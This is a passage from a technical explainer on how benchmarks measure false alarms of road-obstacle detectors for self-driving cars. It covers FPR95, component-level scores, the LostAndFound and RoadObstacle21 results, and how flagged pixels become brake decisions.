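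The dataset's documentation supports Chan and colleagues. A copy of its label file hosted by DHBW Stuttgart, a German university, numbers free road 1 and the individual objects 2 to 43. Everything else is 0: the background, unlabelled pixels, the camera car and the blank border left by image correction. *Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (Ramos, Gehrig and colleagues, 2016), a companion study by much of the same team, likewise used three labels: free space, unexpected obstacles on the road, and background. The annotation archive is also named "gtCoarse" in *lost and found*, an unofficial copy of the dataset.

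When the researchers removed the "ignore" labels, they counted the background as ordinary, although no one had checked what was in it. A skip or a market stall beside the road belongs to no Cityscapes class, so a detector is right to flag it, but the full-frame score would count this as a false positive. Flagging the camera car's bonnet would also count as a false positive, and so might flagging some objects on the road, because the label file gives seven of the 42 object types, perhaps the flat, harmless ones, the same training number as the background.

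Such labels can't plausibly account for most of the alarms. Sky, buildings, trees, parked cars and pavement fill most of a street scene, and all of them are Cityscapes classes. A detector that flags 83% of the surroundings must be wrongly flagging much of that area. The finding that it behaves badly away from the road still holds, but 70.49% isn't a measured error rate on things the detector should recognize.

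It is also strange that PixOOD flags under 2% of the road but over 80% of everything else. Its score compares each patch with known patches of the same class, so a threshold of 0.98 should flag at most about 2% of the road and 2% of the buildings, as long as the images resemble the training set. LostAndFound does resemble Cityscapes, with a similar camera and similar German streets, so the result needs some other explanation. The paper doesn't break the alarms down by class.

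The choice of frames may be part of the explanation. The paper counts 1,203 evaluation frames, whereas NoKnown, the version of LostAndFound on the public leaderboard, has 1,043. Chan and colleagues made NoKnown by removing some faulty labels and the images of children and bicycles, which LostAndFound labels as anomalies although Cityscapes contains both. A network that correctly recognises a child as a person gives the child a low anomaly score, so catching 95% of the obstacle pixels may require a very low threshold. At that threshold, the detector might flag more varied surfaces, such as façades and trees, but not plain asphalt.

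Other detectors do much better on whole scenes. On the Fishyscapes photographs, which come from the same collection but have proper labels for the surroundings, *OoDDINO* reports an FPR95 of 2.52% for an existing detector and 0.06% for its own. About 81% of the pixels in the Fishyscapes validation photographs are scored as ordinary, by the count of Chan and colleagues, although *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* lists Fishyscapes among the benchmarks that score only the road region. Looking beyond the road therefore does not inevitably produce a rate of 70%, but a good road-only score does not show how a detector performs on the rest of the picture, where it may be excellent or nearly useless.

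### Why ordinary pixels get high scores

When most of the scene counts, a large share of false alarms can come from comparing classes whose scores have different scales. *Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) studied a simple detector that uses the network's logits, the raw class scores it computes before turning them into probabilities. The detector gives a pixel a higher anomaly score when its highest logit is lower, but networks give some classes much higher logits than others.

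Suppose, with invented numbers, that a typical road pixel has a top logit of 20 and a typical train pixel has one of 8. A dog that the network mistakes for road might have a top logit of 12. That is very low for road but higher than the typical train pixel's, so any threshold that catches the dog also flags the train.

Jung and colleagues corrected this by measuring each pixel against its own predicted class:

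$$S = \frac{L - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

Here $L$ is the pixel's top logit, and $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the top logits for class $c$ in the training images. If the standard deviation is 3 for road and 2 for train, the dog scores $(12-20)/3$, or about −2.7, and the train scores 0. On the 100 Fishyscapes validation photographs, this rescaling alone reduced FPR95 from 38.1% to 15.5%.

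Detectors also flag the boundaries between classes. Where a building meets the sky, neither class gets a high score, so the edge looks anomalous even though both classes are familiar. In pictures of a detector's output, these edges often appear as thin outlines around objects. Jung and colleagues replaced the scores near each boundary with averages from neighbouring pixels farther from it, working toward the boundary in four rounds. This lowered FPR95 from 15.5% to 14.6%, a much smaller gain than the outlines might suggest.

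They also tried smoothing the scores over a wider area. Without the boundary step, smoothing raised FPR95 slightly, to 15.7%, probably because it spread the high scores at the edges into the regions beside them. With both steps, FPR95 was 14.5%. Smoothing might also erase obstacles as small as noise, as the paper acknowledges, and FPR95 may not reflect this.

Another of their tests shows how false alarms at the FPR95 threshold affect the rest of the software. They took the threshold that catches 95% of unexpected pixels and applied it to ordinary Cityscapes images, treating every flagged pixel as unknown. Without flags, the network's regions overlapped the correct ones by 80.3%, averaged over the classes. With the plain logit detector, the overlap fell to 26.2%, which would have cut the car off from most of its knowledge of its surroundings. With the full corrected version, the overlap was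 68.7%.

Differences between classes should matter less in a road-only test, because nearly all the ordinary pixels belong to one class. Boundaries matter mainly along the edges of the road. Variation within the road itself is the remaining reason detectors flag ordinary pixels.

Shadows are the obvious example. In *FRED*, Malone, Demmel and Glaser (2026) collected about 5,340 samples of camera and laser data at five places near Brisbane, during floods and after the water had gone. They used the data to test programs that detect water on the road. False detections often occurred where a shadow or an uneven surface changed the look of the road, and the researchers warn that such errors can cause phantom braking. The programs look only for water, and the paper gives no false positive rate for shadows, so it is evidence that the problem exists but does not show how common it is in obstacle detectors.

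A method that measures shape instead of appearance could avoid mistaking a shadow for an obstacle, because a shadow has no height. Pinggera and colleagues used two cameras to test whether each patch of the image showed a flat surface, like a road, or an upright one, like an obstacle. But distance measurements became noisy at long range, which caused some of the methods they compared to produce more false positives.

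A detector that has learned too narrow a range of road appearances can flag unfamiliar road surfaces as obstacles. JSRNet, one of the detectors in the survey by Shoeb and colleagues, learns to reconstruct the appearance of road and flags whatever it reconstructs badly. Its FPR95 was 6.6% on LostAndFound but 28.9% on RoadObstacle21, which has more varied surfaces. A successor, DaCUP, can represent several kinds of road at once and also dismisses patches that it can fill in from their surroundings. Its FPR95 was 1.1% on RoadObstacle21 and 7.4% on LostAndFound, slightly worse than JSRNet's. DaCUP's improvement on the more varied roads is consistent with unfamiliar surfaces having caused JSRNet's false alarms, but DaCUP changed several things at once, so the improvement may have other causes.

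A new camera or new weather can shift the scores across an entire image. The corrected detector of Jung and colleagues had an FPR95 of 14.5% on the Fishyscapes photographs but 49.7% on Road Anomaly, a set of 60 pictures from the web. Part of that gap may come from harder objects, since the Road Anomaly pictures contain animals and rocks of many sizes. The flood-detection models of Malone and colleagues also did worse at new sites. One trained at a single site overlapped the true water by 87% there but by only 7% to 31% at the other four. Some of that difference may be due to false alarms, because their scoring rule gives a dry frame a full score only if the model finds no water at all.

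The published obstacle scores leave out some of the worst conditions. Chan and colleagues collected 85 additional images at night and in extreme weather such as snowstorms, but excluded them from their experiments because they differ so much from the training data. The main set includes some night and snow scenes, but a low FPR95 on it is not evidence that a detector would raise few false alarms in a blizzard, when a sudden stop on a slippery road would be especially dangerous.

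### How newer detectors reduce false alarms

Outlier exposure, which means training on images with objects pasted in, has some of the clearest evidence behind it. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses a common version, which takes objects from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and pastes them into Cityscapes scenes at random sizes and places. If the training works, a higher threshold can still catch 95% of obstacle pixels, and fewer road pixels exceed it.

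Shoeb and colleagues measured the effect of outlier exposure on a single network that scores pixels by the entropy of its class probabilities. FPR95 fell from 4.3% to 1.0% on RoadObstacle21 and from 14.9% to 1.2% on LostAndFound, but the network became about two percentage points worse at segmenting the ordinary classes. This may not be worthwhile for a car, since unknown objects are much rarer than cars and pedestrians. UEM, another detector in the survey, avoids the loss by training a separate module and leaving the original network unchanged.

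A detector that raises fewer false alarms at a fixed recall can still raise more in total. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) compared detectors that draw boxes around whole objects. On the RoadAnomaly images, training with pasted objects cut false detections from 6,772 to 1,222, while the number of objects found fell only from 445 to 419. On the RoadObstacle images, the same training made the detector much more sensitive, which raised both the number of objects found, from 142 to 474, and the number of false detections, from 144 to 471. The new detector is better at finding obstacles there, but a car using it at that setting would have more false alarms to deal with.

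Mask-based detectors change the unit of decision from the pixel to the region. A network called Mask2Former first proposes a set of regions, or masks, and then estimates which class each one belongs to. A pixel's score for a class, $q_k$, adds up the support from all the masks that cover it. RbA, short for "rejected by all", turns these into an anomaly score:

$$s = -\sum_{k=1}^{19} \tanh(q_k)$$

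Tanh is 0 at 0 and levels off at 1. If one mask assigns a pixel to road with high confidence, $q_{\text{road}}$ is about 1 and the score is about −0.76. If no mask assigns the pixel to any class, the score is about 0, the highest possible value. A dark patch on the road can get a low score because the mask for the whole road covers it, even if the patch would look odd by itself. This probably also reduces the thin outlines at boundaries.

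RbA had an FPR95 of 3.33% on RoadObstacle21 without outlier exposure and 0.08% with it, so its best result depends heavily on this extra training. The network that extracts its image features has around 200 million parameters, a size that Shoeb and colleagues consider impractical for real-time use in a car.

*OoDDINO* uses coarse-to-fine filtering, with separate thresholds for suspected objects and background, so a stray high score on road far from any suspected object need not trigger an alarm. Besides its gain on the real Fishyscapes photographs, it reduced FPR95 from 0.85% to 0.27% on the scenes with pasted objects.

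The weakness of two-step methods is that an object missed in the first step may be lost for good. Shoeb and colleagues note that methods that use Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, to clean up another detector's output won't find objects that the detector missed.

### Scores, and why the rankings change

The survey by Shoeb and colleagues has results for many detectors on both main road-only datasets, RoadObstacle21 and the NoKnown version of LostAndFound. The table shows a selection from 2025.

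| Detector | How it works | FPR95, RoadObstacle21 | FPR95, LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | Masks, with outlier exposure | 0.08% | 22.57% |
| UEM | Separate module, with outlier exposure | 0.10% | 1.45% |
| DenseHybrid | Model of known classes, with outlier exposure | 0.24% | 2.12% |
| PixOOD | Prototypes of known classes | 0.30% | 4.46% |
| Maximized Entropy | Class probabilities, with outlier exposure | 0.75% | 9.70% |
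| DaCUP | Reconstruction of several kinds of road | 1.13% | 7.36% |
| Maximum softmax | Highest class probability | 16.60% | 33.20% |
| JSRNet | Reconstruction of road | 28.86% | 6.59% |

RbA has the lowest FPR95 of the 25 entries on RoadObstacle21 but ranks twelfth of 16 on LostAndFound, where its FPR95 is about 280 times as high. LostAndFound should be easier, because its camera, light and streets match those of the training images. Yet RbA ranks second there on the survey's score for detecting whole objects, behind LR, which has an FPR95 of 100%.

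A likely reason is the small variety of objects. The NoKnown version has 1,709 labelled obstacles but only seven types, because its frames come from videos in which the same object appears repeatedly as the car approaches. If a detector gives one type low anomaly scores, the error recurs from frame to frame and can easily cover more than 5% of the obstacle pixels. The threshold then has to drop to that object's scores to catch 95% of obstacle pixels, and the detector flags a large part of the road too. RoadObstacle21 has 31 types in 327 images, so missing one type usually raises FPR95 less.

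The same thing happens between other benchmarks. *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2022) found that the detector PEBAL did well on Fishyscapes but failed on both of Chan and colleagues' datasets, while Meta-OoD was stable on those datasets but got worse on Fishyscapes. UEM does well on both datasets in the table, but nobody could have predicted from RoadObstacle21 alone which detectors would.

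The same detection method can have different FPR95 scores in different studies. PixOOD has an FPR95 of 4.46% on LostAndFound in the survey, but de Martino and colleagues reported 1.81% using a smaller vision network and apparently a larger set of frames. Maximized Entropy has 9.70% in the table, but Shoeb and colleagues got 1.15% when they applied the same training method to a newer network. Scores can also differ within a benchmark. Jung and colleagues reported 14.5% for their detector on the public validation photographs of Fishyscapes and 21.5% on its hidden test set. These differences are larger than many of the improvements that papers report.

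The ranking of detectors also depends on the metric. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* describes PixOOD as first on the LostAndFound leaderboard in 2026. In the survey, PixOOD has the highest AUPRC, but four other detectors have a lower FPR95, including UEM, whose FPR95 is less than a third of PixOOD's.

FPR95 on RoadObstacle21 has little room left to improve. Mu and colleagues reported 0.07% in 2026, barely below RbA's 0.08%. Shoeb and colleagues already considered the existing benchmarks saturated in 2025 and called for new datasets with busier streets, moving and partly hidden obstacles, and lidar and radar data as well as camera images.

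## How many false alarms a given FPR95 implies

Even at an FPR95 of 1%, most of the pixels a detector flags are likely to be road, because a street image contains far more road than obstacle.

In RoadObstacle21, an obstacle dataset by Chan and colleagues, obstacles fill 0.12% of the image area and the scored road fills 39.08%. The survey *From Pixel to Mask* (Zhao, Li and Guo, 2025) lists the image size as 1920 by 1080 pixels, so an average image has about 2,490 obstacle pixels and 810,000 road pixels. At the FPR95 threshold, a detector catches 95% of the obstacle pixels, or about 2,360. If its FPR95 is 1%, it also flags about 8,100 road pixels, so only 23% of the flagged pixels belong to obstacles.

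For any test set, the precision at this threshold is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.95\,p}{0.95\,p + \mathrm{FPR}_{95}\,r}$$

where $p$ is the share of the image that is obstacle and $r$ is the share that is scored road. With the shares of RoadObstacle21, the formula gives these results:

| FPR95 | Road pixels flagged per image | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 810 | 74% |
| 1% | 8,100 | 23% |
| 5% | 40,500 | 5.5% |
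| 16.6% | 134,500 | 1.7% |

The last row shows the FPR95 of maximum softmax, which flags 57 road pixels for every obstacle pixel it catches. A detector needs an FPR95 below about 0.29% for more than half of the pixels it flags to be obstacle pixels.

The same FPR95 can imply a different precision on another test set. LostAndFound has the same share of obstacle pixels as RoadObstacle21, 0.12%, but its scored road covers only 15.31% of the image, so an FPR95 of 1% gives a precision of 43% instead of 23%. A method can even have both a higher FPR95 and a higher precision on one test set than on another. Maximized Entropy has an FPR95 of 15.0% on RoadAnomaly21 and 0.75% on RoadObstacle21, but its precision is about 52% on RoadAnomaly21 and 28% on RoadObstacle21, because unknown objects fill 13.83% of the RoadAnomaly21 images.

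Laser scans are even more unbalanced. In *ReinSeg*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) report the number of false points as well as the rate, because a later program has to screen those points. They tested their detector, which adds camera images to laser data, on 1,960 scans containing about 194 million points, of which only 87,499 lay on unexpected objects. The detector's FPR95 was 10.61%, or 20.55 million false points. On average, it flagged about 10,500 false points and 42 correct ones per scan, so about one flagged point in 250 was correct. The laser-only detector it builds on had an FPR95 of 34.85%, or 67.54 million false points, most of them on the road surface.

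### Roads with nothing on them

Every RoadObstacle21 image contains an obstacle, but most frames a car's camera records contain none. In those frames, every flagged pixel is a false alarm, so precision is zero.

Suppose one frame in 10,000 shows an obstacle of average size, and a detector flags 1% of the road in every frame. About one flagged pixel in 34,000 would then belong to an obstacle, compared with nearly one in four on the benchmark. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, but any realistic figure would greatly lower the precision.

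However, the detector might flag less than 1% of a clear road. Some of the false positives in a benchmark image may be pixels bordering the obstacle, where the detector has drawn the outline slightly too wide. Treating those pixels as part of the obstacle would do little harm, and they would not occur on a clear road.

For the best detectors, this possibility makes FPR95 very hard to interpret. Mu and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 0.07% on RoadObstacle21, which is about 570 road pixels per image. Those pixels could form a fringe less than three pixels thick around a 50-by-50-pixel obstacle, in which case the detector might raise no alarm on a clear road. They could also form 11 separate patches of 50 pixels each, any of which might look like a small object in the car's path.

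Images of clear road would show which is the case, but test sets tend to leave them out. The creators of Fishyscapes removed images without objects when they adapted the LostAndFound photographs, according to Zhao and colleagues. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* similarly starts from about 143,000 video frames of Chinese street scenes, of which 51,865 contain objects such as traffic cones and dustbins, and keeps 12,480 in which the object is on the road. This makes sense for measuring how well a detector finds obstacles, but it discards many frames that might have shown how often the detector raises false alarms.

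False positives may also be concentrated on certain roads. A pooled FPR95 of 1% could mean that the detector flags 1% of the road in every image, or 10% in a tenth of the images and none in the rest. In the second case, a car might drive for weeks without a false alarm and then have constant false alarms on one wet street. Chan and colleagues suggest that cracks and leaves can cause false positives, and that a detector may mistake a whole gravel or wet surface for an anomaly. They scored Maximized Entropy by road surface, using a measure that accounts for both missed obstacles and false ones. The method scored 88.7% on gravel but 30.6% on wet roads that reflected the sun.

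### One patch or hundreds of specks

The 8,100 false pixels in the earlier example could form a single patch of 90 by 90 pixels or 810 specks of 10 pixels each, and FPR95 would be the same. The car's path-planning software would probably treat the patch as one large object. It might discard the specks as noise, or it might have too many to process.

To count objects instead of pixels, Chan and colleagues group flagged pixels that touch, even at a corner, into components. They group the pixels of labelled obstacles in the same way, so the benchmark can compare the two sets.

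For a labelled obstacle $k$, the comparison uses an adjusted intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{sIoU}(k) = \frac{|k \cap \hat{K}(k)|}{|(k \cup \hat{K}(k)) \setminus A(k)|}$$

Here $\hat{K}(k)$ is the union of all flagged components that touch the obstacle, and $A(k)$ is the set of pixels belonging to all the other obstacles. Suppose a tyre covers 1,000 pixels, and the detector flags a component containing 800 of them plus 200 pixels of road. The overlap is 800 pixels and the combined area is 1,200, so the sIoU is 0.67. If the component also covered part of a crate beside the tyre, the tyre's sIoU wouldn't change, because the formula leaves out the crate's pixels. Chan and colleagues chose this rule because locating obstacles matters more for driving than counting them.

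For a flagged component, the measure is its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its pixels that are obstacle. In the example without the crate, this is 800 out of 1,000, or 0.8. The benchmark then sets an overlap requirement $\tau$. An obstacle counts as found if its sIoU is above $\tau$, and as missed otherwise. A flagged component counts as false if its PPV is $\tau$ or less. The component F1 score combines these counts:

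$$F_1(\tau) = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FN + FP}$$

where $TP$ is the number of obstacles found, $FN$ the number missed and $FP$ the number of false components. The benchmark's headline score is the average over 11 values of $\tau$, from 0.25 to 0.75.

A false component is closer than a false pixel to what a driver would call a false alarm, but the match is still rough, because a speck counts the same as a patch that blocks the whole lane. The rules can also count a useful detection as an error. If the detector flags the whole tyre and 3,000 pixels of the shadow beside it, both the sIoU and the PPV are 0.25. At $\tau = 0.25$ the benchmark records a missed obstacle and a false component, even though a car would be right to brake for that region.

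### When pixels and objects disagree

Chan and colleagues' 2021 results show that FPR95 is only loosely related to the number of false objects. The detectors are old, but the paper gives full counts for each. The table uses the loosest overlap requirement, $\tau = 0.25$. RoadObstacle21 has 388 obstacles in 327 images.

| Detector | FPR95 | Obstacles found | False components | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
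| Maximized Entropy | 0.8% | 252 | 151 | 63.7% |
| SynBoost | 3.1% | 255 | 352 | 51.3% |
| Image resynthesis | 4.7% | 102 | 743 | 16.5% |
| Maximum softmax | 16.6% | 133 | 1,494 | 13.2% |
| Void classifier | 41.5% | 38 | 350 | 9.8% |
| Embedding density | 46.4% | 243 | 10,972 | 4.2% |
| Road inpainting | 47.1% | 309 | 580 | 48.4% |

The void classifier learns "none of the known classes" as an extra class. Its FPR95 is two and a half times that of maximum softmax, yet it produces less than a quarter as many false components, about one per image compared with between four and five. But it also finds far fewer obstacles. For each obstacle found, it produces about nine false components, compared with about eleven for maximum softmax, so most of its advantage comes from flagging fewer regions overall.

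Road inpainting is a clearer counterexample. It erases patches of road, fills them in from their surroundings and looks for differences from the original image. It finds three times as many obstacles as image resynthesis and has fewer false components, although its FPR95 is ten times as high. Embedding density has almost the same FPR95 as road inpainting but 19 times as many false components, about 34 per image.

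These reversals occur mainly because the benchmark counts components at the threshold with the best pixel F1, which combines precision and recall, and not at the FPR95 threshold. For maximum softmax, the best pixel F1 is 22.5%. At the FPR95 threshold, where precision is 1.7%, the pixel F1 would be only 3.4%, so the components must come from a much stricter threshold. The 1,494 false components are therefore not the objects that would form from the 16.6% of road falsely flagged at the FPR95 threshold.

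A car could not choose its threshold the way the benchmark does, because finding the threshold with the best pixel F1 requires labels for the test images. Shoeb and colleagues point out that engineers rarely have enough labelled unknown objects to set a threshold this way. The threshold with the best pixel F1 also isn't always the best one for whole objects. Chan and colleagues found that another threshold would raise the average component F1 of maximum softmax from 6.9% to 11.0%.

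The benchmark also discards every flagged component smaller than 50 pixels before counting. Without this filter, at $\tau = 0.5$, maximum softmax's false components rise from 1,503 to 9,624 and Maximized Entropy's from 158 to 758. The main result therefore leaves out about four out of five of Maximized Entropy's false components.

Shoeb and colleagues object that the filter hides fragmented false alarms and may discard correct detections of small debris. The second concern is real, since the smallest labelled obstacle covers only 18 pixels, but the filter adds few missed obstacles on this test set. At $\tau = 0.5$, it makes maximum softmax miss one more obstacle and doesn't change the number that Maximized Entropy misses. A car could use a similar filter, though Chan and colleagues chose the size with knowledge of the labelled obstacles, which a car would not have.

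Newer detectors also rank differently by FPR95 and by component F1. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* compared 13 detectors, including two of its own, on LostAndFound video. One of those two, an adaptation of Segment Anything 2, had the lowest FPR95, at 6.2%, but the third-lowest component F1, at 14.7%. A mask-based detector called EAM had the highest component F1, at 46.7%, but an FPR95 of 93.3%.

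### The worst FPR95 and the best object score

FPR95 and the component-level metrics differ most sharply for the detector LR. In the LostAndFound results of Shoeb and colleagues, LR has an FPR95 of 100% but also the highest average component F1, at 72.6%, followed by RbA at 59.3%. LR's average PPV is 95.9%, so almost everything it flags is obstacle.

The explanation lies in how LR works, which Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues (2024), in *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios*, describe. LR doesn't score pixels one by one. It goes through these steps:

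1. It places a regular grid of points over the image and asks the segmentation model Segment Anything to outline whatever lies at each point.
2. It discards poor outlines, duplicates and anything outside the road area.
3. It summarises each remaining segment as a list of 2,048 numbers.
4. It compares that list with 10,000 stored examples of free road and 10,000 stored examples of obstacles, and averages the similarity to the five closest examples in each set.
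5. It labels the segment an obstacle if it is at least as similar to the obstacle examples as to the road examples.

Any pixel without a segment counts as free road by default. A small object that lies between two grid points may not get a segment, and then LR can't flag it, however strange it looks. The researchers report that more than 5% of the obstacles in LostAndFound had no segment of their own.

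Those obstacles have the same default score as the empty road, which covers about 321,000 pixels in the average LostAndFound image. If they contain more than 5% of the obstacle pixels, this shared score explains the FPR95 of 100%. The 2024 paper says that FPR95 "fails" in this case and prints a dash instead of a value. The later survey, which has the same lead author, prints 100.00.

LR would probably cause less phantom braking than any other detector in the table, even though its FPR95 of 100%, taken literally, is the worst possible result. Its weakness is missed obstacles. FPR95 fixes the share of misses at 5% and measures the false alarm rate at that setting, so a detector that can't detect certain objects gets a very high FPR95 even if it almost never raises a false alarm in use.

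LR's decision rule in step 5 is fixed in advance, so its component score doesn't depend on a threshold chosen with the test labels. However, LR's stored examples come from an internal collection of real road obstacles filmed from a test vehicle, while many competing detectors were trained on objects pasted into street scenes or on no obstacles at all. Some of LR's lead may therefore come from better examples rather than from working with segments.

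### Which obstacles make up the missing 5%

The 5% of obstacle pixels that a detector may miss can be entire objects, most likely small ones.

An object's area in the image shrinks with the square of its distance. A crate that covers 2,500 pixels at 20 metres covers only 100 at 100 metres, so a benchmark that pools all pixels gives one nearby crate as much weight as 25 distant ones. The distant crate matters more for driving, because a car at 130 km/h reaches a crate 20 metres ahead in about half a second, too soon to stop.

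Obstacles in RoadObstacle21 range in size from 18 to 77,435 pixels. The set contains about 814,000 obstacle pixels, nearly a tenth of them in the largest obstacle. FPR95 is measured at the threshold where a detector misses 5% of obstacle pixels, which is about 41,000 here. A detector could miss 100 obstacles of 400 pixels each, a quarter of all the obstacles in the set, without its FPR95 getting worse.

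Chan and colleagues sorted obstacles into eight groups by size and counted the obstacles in which a detector flagged no pixels. Detectors missed small obstacles completely much more often than large ones.

*OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares scores for individual objects of different sizes across three test sets. UGainS, a detector that combines RbA with Segment Anything, scored 34.4% on objects of 1,000 to 10,000 pixels but 8.5% on smaller ones. Mask2Anomaly, another mask-based detector, fell from 30.3% to 1.3%. The scores depend on how accurately a detector outlines each object, and small objects are harder to outline, so the low scores overstate how often detectors miss them entirely.

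A detector can miss all of the difficult small objects without raising its FPR95 if they contain less than 5% of the obstacle pixels. If they contain slightly more, its FPR95 may rise sharply, as LR's does. Adding a few distant bricks to a test set could therefore turn a very good FPR95 into a very bad one, even though the detector's output on every other image is unchanged.

### Scoring segments instead of pixels

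Making decisions about whole segments, as LR does, can reduce scattered false alarms. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to pixel scores from any detector. It divides the image into segments with Segment Anything 3 and gives every pixel in a segment that segment's average anomaly score. A few high-scoring pixels on an otherwise ordinary surface then have little effect.

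Averaging can also create false alarms. If a segment covers a patch of road where many scores are too high, the whole patch gets a high score. To prevent this, SAFe uses the segmentation model to find everything that matches the words "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", and gives those areas the lowest score in the image. In one of the paper's examples, this removes a false alarm caused by a drawing on the road. SAFe has the best results to date on the obstacle images of Chan and colleagues.

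The model may include a real obstacle, such as a flat grey board on grey asphalt, in its outline of the road. The obstacle would then get the lowest score in the image, and no later step could recover it. If such errors covered more than 5% of the obstacle pixels, SAFe's FPR95 could jump in the same way as LR's.

### Counting individual objects

Other researchers have changed the score rather than the detector. Nekrasov and colleagues relabelled RoadAnomaly21, RoadObstacle21 and the Fishyscapes photographs so that each object has its own outline. Their benchmark, OoDIS, requires a detector to output separate objects, each with a confidence value. An object counts as correct if its outline overlaps the true one by at least a set amount, from 50% to 95%. The main score is average precision computed over objects instead of pixels, so a distant brick counts as much as a nearby crate. The score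 includes objects as small as 10 pixels.

UGainS, the best of the three detectors in the original tests, had an average precision of only 25.2%, and Nekrasov and colleagues observed that it produced too many false objects. They report that it made 12.4 predictions per image when it had to draw boxes around objects. The test images contain about 2.2 objects each, so at least ten of those predictions must have been false alarms or duplicates.

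That number comes from a deliberately low confidence threshold, and a car would use a higher one, so it doesn't show how much phantom braking to expect. Average precision doesn't show how many false objects would remain at the higher threshold either. It is computed from predictions ranked by confidence, and false objects ranked below the last correct one don't reduce it. A detector can therefore have a high average precision and still need a carefully chosen threshold to be usable.

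*Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes two object scores that researchers use for laser scans, one of which leaves out false alarms. Panoptic quality counts both missed objects and predictions that match no object. Unknown quality measures only how well a detector retrieves unknown objects, with no penalty for false positives. A high unknown quality is therefore no evidence against phantom braking, and the paper warns that too many false alarms can disrupt the car's path planning.

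*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) criticises earlier tests of detectors that draw boxes because FPR95 and AUROC can't reveal that a detector has ignored an unknown object completely. These scores measure how well the detector sorts the boxes it has drawn, so an object without a box isn't counted. The opposite happens with LR, because the obstacles it misses still have labelled pixels and can push its FPR95 to 100%. *FindMeIfYouCan* recommends scores from research on open-set detection, which count the unknown objects a detector has ignored.

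### Measuring how much the threshold matters

Even a good object score may hold only at one precise threshold. If the best setting is 0.62 and the detector performs badly at 0.58 or 0.66, a small change in lighting or in the camera could bring a flood of false alarms. Ackermann and Sakaridis (2023), in *Maskomaly*, proposed the maximal detection margin to measure this sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{MDM} = \max\,(y - x) \quad \text{such that } d(z) > T \text{ for every threshold } z \text{ in } [x, y]$$

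Here $d(z)$ is any performance score at threshold $z$, such as pixel F1, and $T$ is the lowest acceptable score. Anomaly scores run from 0 to 1, so a margin of 0.5 means the detector performs acceptably over a continuous range covering half of all possible thresholds.

The Maskomaly paper compared the standard version of its own detector with Maximized Entropy on the 60 Road Anomaly pictures. Maximized Entropy had the higher average precision, 79.7% compared with 70.9%. But Maskomaly kept its pixel F1 above 60% over a wider margin, 67.1% of the threshold range compared with 25.2%. For an F1 above 70%, the margins were 35.9% for Maskomaly and 9.2% for Maximized Entropy. Maskomaly also had the lower FPR95, 11.9% compared with 19.3%, so FPR95 ranked the two detectors here in the same order as the margin and in the opposite order to average precision.

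Shoeb and colleagues consider the margin a step in the right direction, but it depends on the scale of the scores, a flaw that FPR95 does not share. Suppose a detector works well only at thresholds between 0.4 and 0.5. Rescaling the scores could stretch that range to between 0.1 and 0.9 and compress the scores outside it. The margin would rise from 0.1 to 0.8 without changing the decisions the detector could make. A wide margin is useful if it means that real changes in weather or lighting do little harm, and testing that requires images taken in those conditions.

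A margin calculated from pixel F1 also has F1's bias toward large objects, and it isn't informative on pictures of clear road, where F1 is zero or undefined at every threshold. A detector could have a wide margin on pictures of cows and boulders and still flag shadows on every empty street.

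## From flagged pixels to a brake command

Before a car brakes for pixels that a detector has flagged, its software has to group them into objects, work out where each object is, and judge whether the car will hit it. Usually it also waits to see whether the object is still there in the next few frames. Each step removes some false alarms but can also remove a real hazard.

Carmakers rarely publish how their cars turn detections into brake commands, but two papers from 2026 describe complete systems. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026) adds an emergency brake to a simulated car that relies on a front camera. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a backup brake that uses a single lidar, or laser scanner. The camera system recognises seven kinds of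 road user and would ignore a tyre, while the lidar system can react to any solid object in the car's path. Neither system starts from anomaly scores, but the output of an obstacle detector could go through the same later steps.

### Grouping the pixels and placing the object

The software joins neighbouring flagged pixels into one object and usually discards very small groups. This removes noise, but it can also remove small or distant hazards. For example, an object that covers 100 pixels at 20 metres covers fewer than 50 beyond about 28 metres. If the software discards groups of fewer than 50 pixels, as the benchmark of Chan and colleagues does, the car would not react to the object until it was within about 28 metres, which is too close to stop from motorway speed. Pan and colleagues also set a minimum size, which is higher for objects that seem to float than for those that touch the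 ground.

Lidar measures distance directly, but a single camera image doesn't. Hiratsuka and colleagues assume that the road is flat and that the bottom edge of an object touches it. On a flat road, a camera at height $h$ that sees a point at an angle $\theta$ below the horizon is at a distance of

$$d = \frac{h}{\tan\theta}$$

For a camera 1.4 metres above the road, a point on the road 40 metres away is 2 degrees below the horizon. If a bump tilts the car by half a degree, the distance estimated from that angle changes to 32 or 53 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt.

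This step removes false alarms in the sky, because those pixels correspond to no point on the ground. The shadow beside the tyre remains because it lies on the road, so the formula gives it a plausible position, as if something were standing there. The formula can also misplace a real hazard. If a ladder sticks out behind a truck, its lowest visible point is above the road, so the formula places it farther away than it is.

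### Whether the object is in the way, and how soon

Next, the software discards objects outside the car's path. Hiratsuka and colleagues keep only objects within 1.3 metres of the planned line.

This step can remove nearly all false objects. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) studied the errors of three object detectors on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. The first test kept every false object that the car could hit if either one changed speed or direction moderately, which left 107,937. A stricter test assumed that both would continue as they were, which left 1,465. The number that would have required substantial braking fell from 12,562 to 99.

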